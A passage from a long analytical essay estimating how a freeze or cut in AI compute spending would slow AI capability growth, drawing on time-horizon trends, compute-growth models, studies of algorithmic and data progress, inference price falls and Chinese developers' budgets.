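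The formula gives the rate at which growth settles after a change in compute. Whitfill and colleagues expect settling to take only months while compute is growing fast, but it would take longer if experimental compute stopped growing. In that case, the second equation implies that software growth halves after 1/(β × g) years, where g is its initial rate. If software improves 3.5-fold a year, as the paper estimates, g is about 1.26, and the halving takes between 10 and 32 months for β between 0.3 and 1. A commenter under Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) made a similar guess of two or three years, without using the equation, if companies paused all growth in compute and all hiring. So software progress could look healthy for a year or more after a crash even if this model is right.

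One objection is that research depends on people as well as chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E in the second equation with a mixture of compute and labour, E^(1−α) × L^α, and set α at 0.67, which gives labour twice the weight of compute. Halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, while its compute grew much faster.

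By the same arithmetic, stopping the growth of compute would cut horizon growth by about 90 per cent. The remaining tenth depends on OpenAI continuing to expand its staff by 60 per cent a year, which a company in financial trouble would probably not do. Whitfill and colleagues likewise note that the original result holds exactly if hiring slows along with compute.

### Testing the power law

If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for AI models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They also ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

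This gave 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level but required them all to share one slope. That slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so larger models had less data per parameter. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

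The fit is good, but the test is weak because it covers only two families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and other theories also predict a straight line. A curve with diminishing returns to compute fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The paper's estimate of software progress, which also depends on the slope, has a confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

The slope may also not apply to today's models because of the range in which it was measured. The Llama and Qwen models probably had horizons of minutes or less, like GPT-4. Fithian found that in part of this range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. A slope measured partly there may be too steep for tasks that take hours or days.

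### A forecast that events have overtaken

To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget up to 2030, which The Information had reported. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this projection, AI would first complete tasks that take a person a month with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its historical rate. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

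Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more than easier ones, because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly. The delays are also longer if returns to compute diminish. With the better-fitting curve, the delay before AI can do week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

The assumption that horizons grow at a constant rate no longer holds. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months instead of every seven. Starting from 27 hours, models need 2.6 more doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours. At the current pace, that would take between nine and ten months, until around September 2027, well before both of the paper's dates. The possible 2.3-fold error in horizons that ErnestScribbler found would move the date by only about four months.

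METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks every estimate above 16 hours on its older tasks as unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks, but nobody has yet tested the trend at 167 hours.

Faster growth in compute can't easily explain the change. If horizon growth were still proportional to compute growth, training compute would now have to be growing 15- to 23-fold a year, up from four- to fivefold. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the explanation at Anthropic. Either each unit of effective compute now yields more capability than it used to, or something other than compute is improving the software.

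This casts more doubt on the paper's dates than on its warning about compute. A second source of progress may have appeared, but the first could still matter. Whitfill and colleagues had also already written that the model is accurate only while compute is the main bottleneck in research.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI improves software, the better software makes AI better at research, and progress speeds up without new chips. Its main equation does not include research labour, so AI cannot supply any. If such a loop were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating on a fixed supply of compute, which is known as a software-only singularity.

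Their labour version gives the condition for such a loop. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λα − β). Software improves at an increasing rate if λα is larger than β, and keeps improving but at a falling rate if λα is smaller.

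With the paper's figures, λα/β is 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64. Because this is below 1, the loop softens the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. Even if experiments needed no compute, the value would be 0.95, still just below 1. But this calculation counts only how many AI researchers the chips can run, and better software also makes those researchers more skilled. If doubling A tripled the effective amount of research labour, the loop would just about sustain itself.

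These numbers are too uncertain to settle whether the loop would keep accelerating, but they imply that AI would have to increase effective research labour about 60-fold a year to keep horizons doubling every seven months on fixed compute. The median OpenAI researcher's AI output grew 50-fold in seven months, but most of that output is surely worth far less than an equal amount of a researcher's work.

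METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, builds the loop in from the start. Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI has automated half of all research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100 per cent but never reaches it. Kwa drew the parameters from ranges based on other models and colleagues' opinions, and called them "basically educated guesses". In the median run, AI has automated 99 per cent of AI research by 2032.

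That forecast assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Kwa found that the weights given to labour and compute made little difference to the forecast date, because both grow quickly in every run. In a spending freeze, neither would grow quickly, and the weights would matter a great deal. Kwa gives labour 12 to 35 per cent of the total weight, while Whitfill and colleagues give it 67 per cent.

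At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Raising the share of research tasks that are automated from 50 to 99 per cent then multiplies the human effort on each remaining task by 50, but research output by only about 2.3. Fifteen months of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year would raise output by the same amount. If Kwa's weights are right, almost complete automation of AI research would therefore make up for little more than a year of lost compute growth.

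AI has sped up progress sooner than forecasters expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is now speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. One of their simpler methods gives that date without assuming any further acceleration.

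If they are right, a financial correction would probably come too late to prevent it, because compute that companies have already bought or ordered would cover most of the remaining time. But their revised forecast depends heavily on METR's rough guess that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up. They also could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong, so it is hard to know whether the revised forecast is any better.

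### A spending freeze and a spending cut in numbers

No published model covers a spending freeze or cut of the kind that might follow a correction, so the following example is an original calculation. It applies the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues to the present pace of growth. It assumes that new capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 49 per cent more compute each year, both close to recent trends.

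Suppose that on the day spending freezes, companies are buying compute at a rate of 1 unit a year. Since purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, everything bought before then adds up to 1/ln 2.5, or 1.09 units. After the freeze, the same annual spending buys 49 per cent more compute each year. Purchases in the first year come to 0.49/ln 1.49, or 1.23 units, so the compute stock rises from 1.09 to 2.32 units, or 2.13-fold. The stock then grows 1.79-fold in the second year, with purchases of 1.83 units, and 1.66-fold in the third, with purchases of 2.73 units.

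Under the proportional rule, the doubling time of the horizon is

3.6 months × ln 2.5 / ln(growth of the compute stock in that year)

For the first year of a freeze, this is 3.6 × 0.916 / 0.754, or 4.4 months. In a spending cut, companies buy half as much each year as in a freeze. The last two columns of the table show how long the horizon takes to grow from 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) and to a working year (2,000 hours).

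| Case | Growth of compute stock in years 1, 2 and 3 | Horizon doubling time in months, years 1, 2 and 3 | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price fall only | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 9 to 10 | 22 |
| Spending freeze | 2.13, 1.79, 1.66 | 4.4, 5.7, 6.5 | 11 | 33 |
| Spending cut (spending halves and stays there) | 1.56, 1.54, 1.52 | 7.4, 7.7, 7.9 | 20 | 48 |

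A spending freeze would hardly delay the first milestone, because the compute stock would still more than double in the first year, but it would delay the second by almost a year. If spending halved for good, horizons would grow about threefold a year, close to their pace from 2019 to 2025, instead of tenfold. In both cases the horizon doubling time would approach 8.3 months, the pace that cheaper chips alone can sustain.

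The starting doubling time of 3.6 months may be too short, because part of today's pace may come from shifts in how companies use their compute, which cannot continue for long, rather than from the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute. If the underlying doubling time is still seven months, a freeze would lengthen it to 8.5 months in the first year and almost 13 in the third, and a cut would lengthen it to 14 or 15. Horizons would still grow, but much more slowly than they do now.

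The example also leaves out several things that would change the result:

- **Retired chips.** If chips last four years, retirements would take only about 6 per cent off the stock by the end of the third year of a freeze, and 11 per cent in a cut. Most of the stock is always recent while purchases are growing this fast.
- **Chip prices.** A slump in demand would probably squeeze chipmakers' profits. The commenter who guessed at a two- or three-year lag estimates that losing most of Nvidia's margin would make data centres that use its chips 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. If prices halved along with spending, companies could buy as much compute as in a freeze.
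- **Shifts between uses.** A company can move chips from serving customers to research, or do the opposite when it needs cash. The first would keep capability growing faster than the table shows, and the second would slow it further.
- **Delays.** Chips ordered before the crash would keep arriving for months, so the slowdown would start later.

The biggest omission is the feedback loop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to see how much it could matter. The paper is about international agreements to pause AI, but it contains a simple model of how capability grows after AI has automated machine-learning engineering:

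dF/dt = φ(F) × (research compute)^½

F is capability, which runs from 0 at that point to 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over that range, because better models do better research. Because of the square root, a company needs four times the compute to double its pace. Gan sets the constants so that F takes 18 months to rise from 0 to 1 if compute doubles every six months.

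With the compute paths from the table, the same equation gives about 21 months if spending keeps growing, 22 if it is frozen, 25 if it is cut, and 32 if no new chips are added. In this model a severe financial crash delays progress by less than a year, whereas under the proportional rule progress stops when compute stops growing.

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. They depend mostly on the assumption that research productivity rises tenfold. The model also begins after AI has taken over machine-learning engineering, so it can't show how a crash would affect the time needed to reach that point. How much a correction slows AI progress may therefore depend on when it happens. If AI is already doing most of the research by then, and Gan's assumption is roughly right, losing new compute would matter much less than it would today.

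### Compute growth may slow without a crash

The table compares a freeze and a cut in spending with continued growth at the present rate. If spending growth was going to slow anyway, a correction would reduce capability growth by less than the table indicates.

Nesov argued that growth in computing power would slow after about 2028. The largest training systems grew from about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022 to a planned 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years, or about 3.55-fold a year. Most of the increase came from higher spending, since computing power per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year. A system on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and Nesov thought companies could not afford the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

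Once funding stops rising, growth falls to the 1.4-fold a year that cheaper hardware provides. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase in computing power from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. Nesov's systems fall to this rate immediately because Nesov considers the largest single system that a fixed sum can buy. The worked example approaches the same rate gradually, since the world's total stock of compute takes years to adjust to slower growth in purchases.

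Commenters questioned the 1.4-fold figure. One expected chip factories to keep expanding output by 30 per cent a year and chips to improve by 20 per cent a year, which together give 1.56-fold growth a year. Nesov replied that even eliminating chipmakers' margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because it would lower prices only once.

Some of Nesov's other reasons for expecting a slowdown now look weaker. In 2025 there was no public evidence that reinforcement learning could do much more than bring out abilities a model already had, and Nesov thought it might soon reach a limit. Reasoning models have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Nesov also expected a shortage of natural text, which would be a problem even if the money did not run out. A model trained on the $140 billion system might need 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about six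 times as many as one large public archive of the web contained before 2023.

The limit on spending may also be higher than Nesov thought. A $140 billion system would cost less than a fifth of what the five largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, though that money also has to pay for many other data centres and a lot of inference.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, instead finds no strong reason to expect compute, data, hardware or power to stop present trends before 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. This forecast holds only if investment keeps growing, so it does not cover a financial correction. The report lists investor sentiment as one of the few credible causes of a slowdown.

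It also describes how larger training runs could soften the effect of a spending freeze. Training a single frontier model used only about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI chips while the run lasted, so training runs can grow faster than the total stock of chips. If they kept growing fivefold a year through a three-year freeze, one run would end up using about half of the world's AI chips. No company could do that while rivals and paying customers also needed chips, but one year of growth at that rate would raise the share only to about 6 per cent.

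### How long it takes to add compute

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that growth in computing power will slow because bigger projects take longer. Lead time is the delay between planning an AI project and releasing the model. A small laboratory can rent chips within days, but a company that wants a hundred times as many has to build a data center first, and projects beyond a certain size require a new chip factory.

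| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

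One estimate is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to around 2035.

The step from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so the longer lead times add less than two years directly. The rest of the delay depends on investors' behaviour. Edelman and Ho assume that investors will pay for one round and wait to see what the resulting models earn before paying for the next, so longer projects make each wait longer.

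Investors have not been that patient so far. Hyperscaler spending is set to almost double in 2026, even though many data centres from earlier rounds are unfinished. Construction can also go faster than the table suggests: xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Edelman and Ho acknowledge this case and say the delay per tenfold increase could be as short as four months.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which together raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises economic output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A single hypothetical planner decides how much to invest, aiming to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. With perfect foresight, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI straight away, a result that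 Edelman and Ho call dubious.

GATE includes costs for expanding too fast, and users can switch on an option in which the planner is unsure how much compute automation will require and learns from experience. That lowers investment. But the planner cares only about long-run consumption and has no lenders to repay or shareholders who might sell. Investment can therefore fall because AI looks less useful than expected, but not because bond yields have risen or a heavily indebted company has run out of cash. GATE also leaves out software improvements whose value depends on the scale of compute. It is therefore more useful for showing why investors might keep paying for AI than for estimating what happens when they stop.

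In a correction, long lead times would at first protect progress and later slow the recovery. A nearly finished data centre is usually worth completing, and its chips will train models for years. But if a chipmaker cancels a new factory during a two-year slump and starts again when money returns, the factory's first chips arrive four to five years after the restart. The table of freezes and cuts omits the delay between spending and new compute, so it understates how long a deep cut would hold back growth after spending recovered.

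## Whether software gains depend on more computing power

The worked example of a spending freeze assumed that software progress slows along with compute because researchers need chips for experiments. Software progress may also depend on compute because some improvements bring larger gains in larger training runs. If a laboratory's training runs stop growing, those gains stop growing too, including gains from ideas it already has.

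Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A laboratory that stopped adding chips would keep the threefold annual gain from software only if software improves regardless of compute. If the software gains come mostly from larger training runs, the laboratory would lose most of those gains too.

### Taking a language model apart

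Language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI worked on. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible. Both studies cover pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text.

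The researchers built a small modern model and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. They varied the activation function, the way the model tracks word order, the normalisation of its internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters during training. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. If the old version needs 10 units of compute and the new one needs 5, the new component's gain is twofold.

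Most of the gains were less than twofold, and they overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change of basic design described below, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with estimates from other research for inventions the team couldn't test, the total at small scale was below 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

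The team then trained models of several sizes and found that the gains from most components did not grow with compute. A Transformer with its later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as one without them. The exception was the Transformer itself, the design behind nearly all current language models. Before 2017 the usual design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones.

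The research group Forethought summarises the comparison in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations (single calculations) and about 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their figures slightly, to 7.9 and 29 times at two levels of prediction error, and extrapolate to 77 times for a training run of typical size in 2017.

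### Why the gain stops when compute does

If each design's avoidable error falls as a power of compute, the Transformer's advantage is a power of compute as well:

gain = k × C^γ

Here C is compute and k is a constant. Forethought's two figures give γ = log(28/6) / log(100), or about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM should have grown 4.1^0.33, or 1.6-fold, every year after 2017 even if nobody had invented anything else. Gundlach and colleagues get growth of 63 per cent a year from their own curves.

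When C stops growing, so does the gain. The laboratory keeps the advantage it has, but the yearly 60 per cent disappears.

That 60 per cent was not an improvement on the previous year's Transformer. New models show rapid software progress when measured against an LSTM, but may show none when measured against an earlier Transformer. Much of what earlier studies counted as software progress came from larger training runs.

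The second gain that depended on scale came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training text. A recipe from 2020 put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. The two recipes perform about equally well in small training runs. Chinchilla scaling does better in large ones, but the gain stays below tenfold over most of the range that developers have used.

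On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the corrected recipe account for 89 per cent of the gain explained in the first version of the paper and 88 per cent in the revised version. The revised version's total explained gain is 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the corrected recipe a factor of 3.7, and log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) is 0.88.

Suppose that 88 per cent of today's software progress, on the same logarithmic scale, is proportional to growth in compute, and that the rest would continue at its current rate after a crash. In the earlier example of a spending freeze, software progress would slow from threefold a year to about 2.5-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the third. If spending halved, it would slow to 1.8-fold in the first year. If compute stopped growing altogether, software would improve by only 14 per cent a year.

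### How far to trust the 88 per cent

The experiments used tiny models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about frontier models rest on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude, to 10^23 operations. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. He gathered from speaking to Gundlach that the project was itself short of compute. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap.

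Forethought thinks the paper may instead understate how much depends on scale. The paper treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, as a constant twofold gain. One later study puts that gain at 7-fold at 10^22 operations, and another puts it at 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ, but the gain grows with compute in both studies.

Forethought also reworks the paper's results to show the efficiency gains without growth in compute. In the first version of the paper, efficiency improves 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it improves 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the original switch to the Transformer, and a laboratory can't count on a comparable advance during a recession. The rest is about 2.6-fold over eight years, or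 13 per cent a year, with 1.3-fold from refinements to the Transformer and 2-fold from mixture-of-experts.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and has never trained a language model, reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected recipe, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some progress twice. For example, if Anthropic buys more chips, its chip utilisation might fall from 60 to 40 per cent until engineers fix the connections between the chips. The company could count that repair as a 1.5-fold software gain, even though it only restores the earlier utilisation.

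This kind of engineering might be more valuable in a freeze, though. With the hardware fixed, engineers could stop repairing what each expansion breaks and work on getting more out of the chips they have. Byrnes guesses that such work can make a fixed setup perhaps three times as fast, even after the easiest improvements are gone. But the gains are limited, because a company can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

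### Whether better data explains the rest

Ho collected published estimates of software progress in February 2026 and found uncertainty ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. In that article, Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so researchers fit trends to a few models. They also tend to assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one of Ho's estimates up to nine times too fast.

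Most of these methods also don't account for scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes in its main estimate that better software raises capability by the same amount at every level of training compute. Testing this assumption would require models trained with the same software but very different amounts of compute, and few such models exist at the frontier.

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce tenfold progress a year. At that rate, OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, would differ a millionfold in efficiency, but their designs are not that different. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the gap, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models for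 the tasks developers care about. Millidge accepts that algorithms have recently begun to matter more, particularly in reinforcement learning.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a direct test. The experimenters took a typical public model recipe and data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

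Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The gains seem to overlap here too, although the experimenters found little interaction between data and recipes on benchmark scores. They also warn that small models benefit most from careful filtering. A large model can learn from mediocre text and may do better with more of it.

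Byrnes offers another check using nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. The split is a guess, but if the hardware share is right, software improvements cut the cost of matching GPT-2 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

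| Estimate | What it covers | Software gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All training, frontier models | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, first version | Pre-training since 2017, with compute growing | 3.5-fold |
| Forethought, reworking the same results | Pre-training since 2017, with compute fixed at 10^18 operations | 1.9-fold |
| Byrnes on nanochat | Matching GPT-2, hardware savings removed | 1.9-fold |
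| Dwarkesh Podcast | Data and model recipes at up to 10^19 operations | 1.6-fold |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3-fold |

All the estimates for small or fixed amounts of compute are below twofold a year. At 1.6- to 1.9-fold, a laboratory with no growth in compute would keep only 17 to 24 per cent of the 15-fold growth in the opening example, measured on a logarithmic scale. This may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI's figure is higher partly for a reason unrelated to scale, which is that it includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training that the small experiments leave out. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

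Better data costs money, however. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A company that is cutting costs could cut those contracts as easily as its chip orders. Filtering existing text is cheaper, but most of the data sets in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment are selections from the same archive of the web, and developers can improve a selection from a fixed archive only so many times. Synthetic data avoids that limit, but generating it takes compute, usually to run a large model.

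### Reinforcement learning

None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, which has probably contributed more than anything else to recent gains. Nobody has measured how its benefit changes with scale as cleanly as Gundlach's team did for the Transformer. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

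The technical report for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a Chinese model family, shows coding scores rising as the developers spend more on reinforcement learning. That spending totaled $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. The gains take compute, but a company that can afford a $500 million frontier training run could pay for this much reinforcement learning in almost any crash. It might not be able to afford as much as frontier models will need in two years.

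Some gains need hardly any new compute. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines two saved versions of a model from a single finished training run, one very accurate and one that gives shorter answers. The method works out how each differs from the starting model, keeps the main part of the accurate version's changes, and adds what the other version contributes. The combined model beats every version saved during the original run, with no further training. A laboratory with years of old training runs in storage could try this with little compute, but it would still need new runs once it had used up the old ones.

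### What falling prices measure

People who expect software improvements to keep AI advancing through a crash often point to how quickly AI gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by some of the same researchers, found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

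Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can host them. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include data.

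More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. That is about 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. Epoch AI's older *AI inference price trends* found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

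But all these studies measure the cost of doing things AI can already do. The cost of reaching new capabilities has been rising. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, about half the improvement was associated with higher spending per question. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly making the models more expensive to run.

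The falling price also depends on progress at the frontier. Byrnes thinks the main reason old capabilities get cheaper is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger, better one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's capability and took 3 per cent of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original. If frontier models stopped improving, distillation could keep making their abilities cheaper for a while, but small models would eventually have little left to learn from them.

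More efficient inference could still help a laboratory that can't buy chips. Suppose it uses half its compute to serve customers and half for research, and inference efficiency triples. It can then serve the same customers with a sixth of its compute and move the other third to research, which raises its research compute by two-thirds. This only works if customers don't use more AI when prices fall, and so far they have used more.

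### Final training runs and experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. Other estimates give similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

A laboratory under financial pressure could therefore protect its next model. If it lost half its research compute, it could keep its final runs at full size by cutting experiments from 90 units to 40. If its compute merely stopped growing, it could make its final runs five times larger by cutting experiments from 90 units to 50. That would provide another year of the gains that depend on scale, but the laboratory could do it only once. Fewer experiments now would also mean fewer improvements for later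 models.

How much a laboratory would lose depends on which experiments it could skip. Some are surely wasteful, and AI might help to choose better ones. If a laboratory matched the 2.3-fold efficiency that Claude Opus 5.5 showed on TasteVal, 40 units of computing power would do the work of 92. But TasteVal compared the model with human experts, so a laboratory that already relies on AI to plan its experiments would gain less.

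The obvious way to economise is to run smaller experiments. These may be good enough for testing a new optimiser, since Gundlach's team found about the same benefit at every size they tried. But small tests are worst at finding the improvements that have mattered most. The two recipes for dividing compute looked alike in small runs, and it took many expensive runs to expose the mistake. Small tests can also be too encouraging. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

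Ho suspects that large gains that don't need more compute are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. This argument is weakened by the fact that researchers had good reason to work on methods that would help in larger runs while compute was growing several-fold a year. A freeze in compute would change what is worth looking for. Forethought adds that each increase in scale makes a new set of improvements discoverable, so the record of small models is a poor guide to whether many or few remain at today's scale.

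AI that does research could also find software improvements faster. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong that effect must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Each one-point rise in a model's score on Epoch AI's combined index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain per point at 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising.

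## What developers with less money have achieved

Several Chinese companies have spent years building models with far less compute than their American rivals, and on most public tests their best models are three to seven months behind. This shows that a developer can get close to the frontier on a modest budget. It is weaker evidence about a correction, because the American leaders kept spending throughout and the Chinese companies could learn from the results of that spending. Nobody has seen what happens to a leading AI laboratory that loses its funding.

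### How much less they have

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, where American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips.

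DeepSeek became the best-known of these developers in January 2025, when its R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 and sent technology shares down. Ho estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and that o1 took perhaps ten times as many, though the o1 figure is speculative. DeepSeek did have money, however. *LLM History Series* traces it to High-Flyer, a profitable Chinese trading fund that reportedly owned tens of thousands of Nvidia chips before the export controls took effect.

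Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is also well funded. It raised $3.5 billion in July 2026, after aiming for $1–2 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). That would pay for seven frontier training runs at $500 million each, but it is less than half a per cent of what the five largest US hyperscalers expect to spend this year. A White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, so it may also have had better chips than the export controls allow.

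Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models and scored them on its combined index of benchmarks:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
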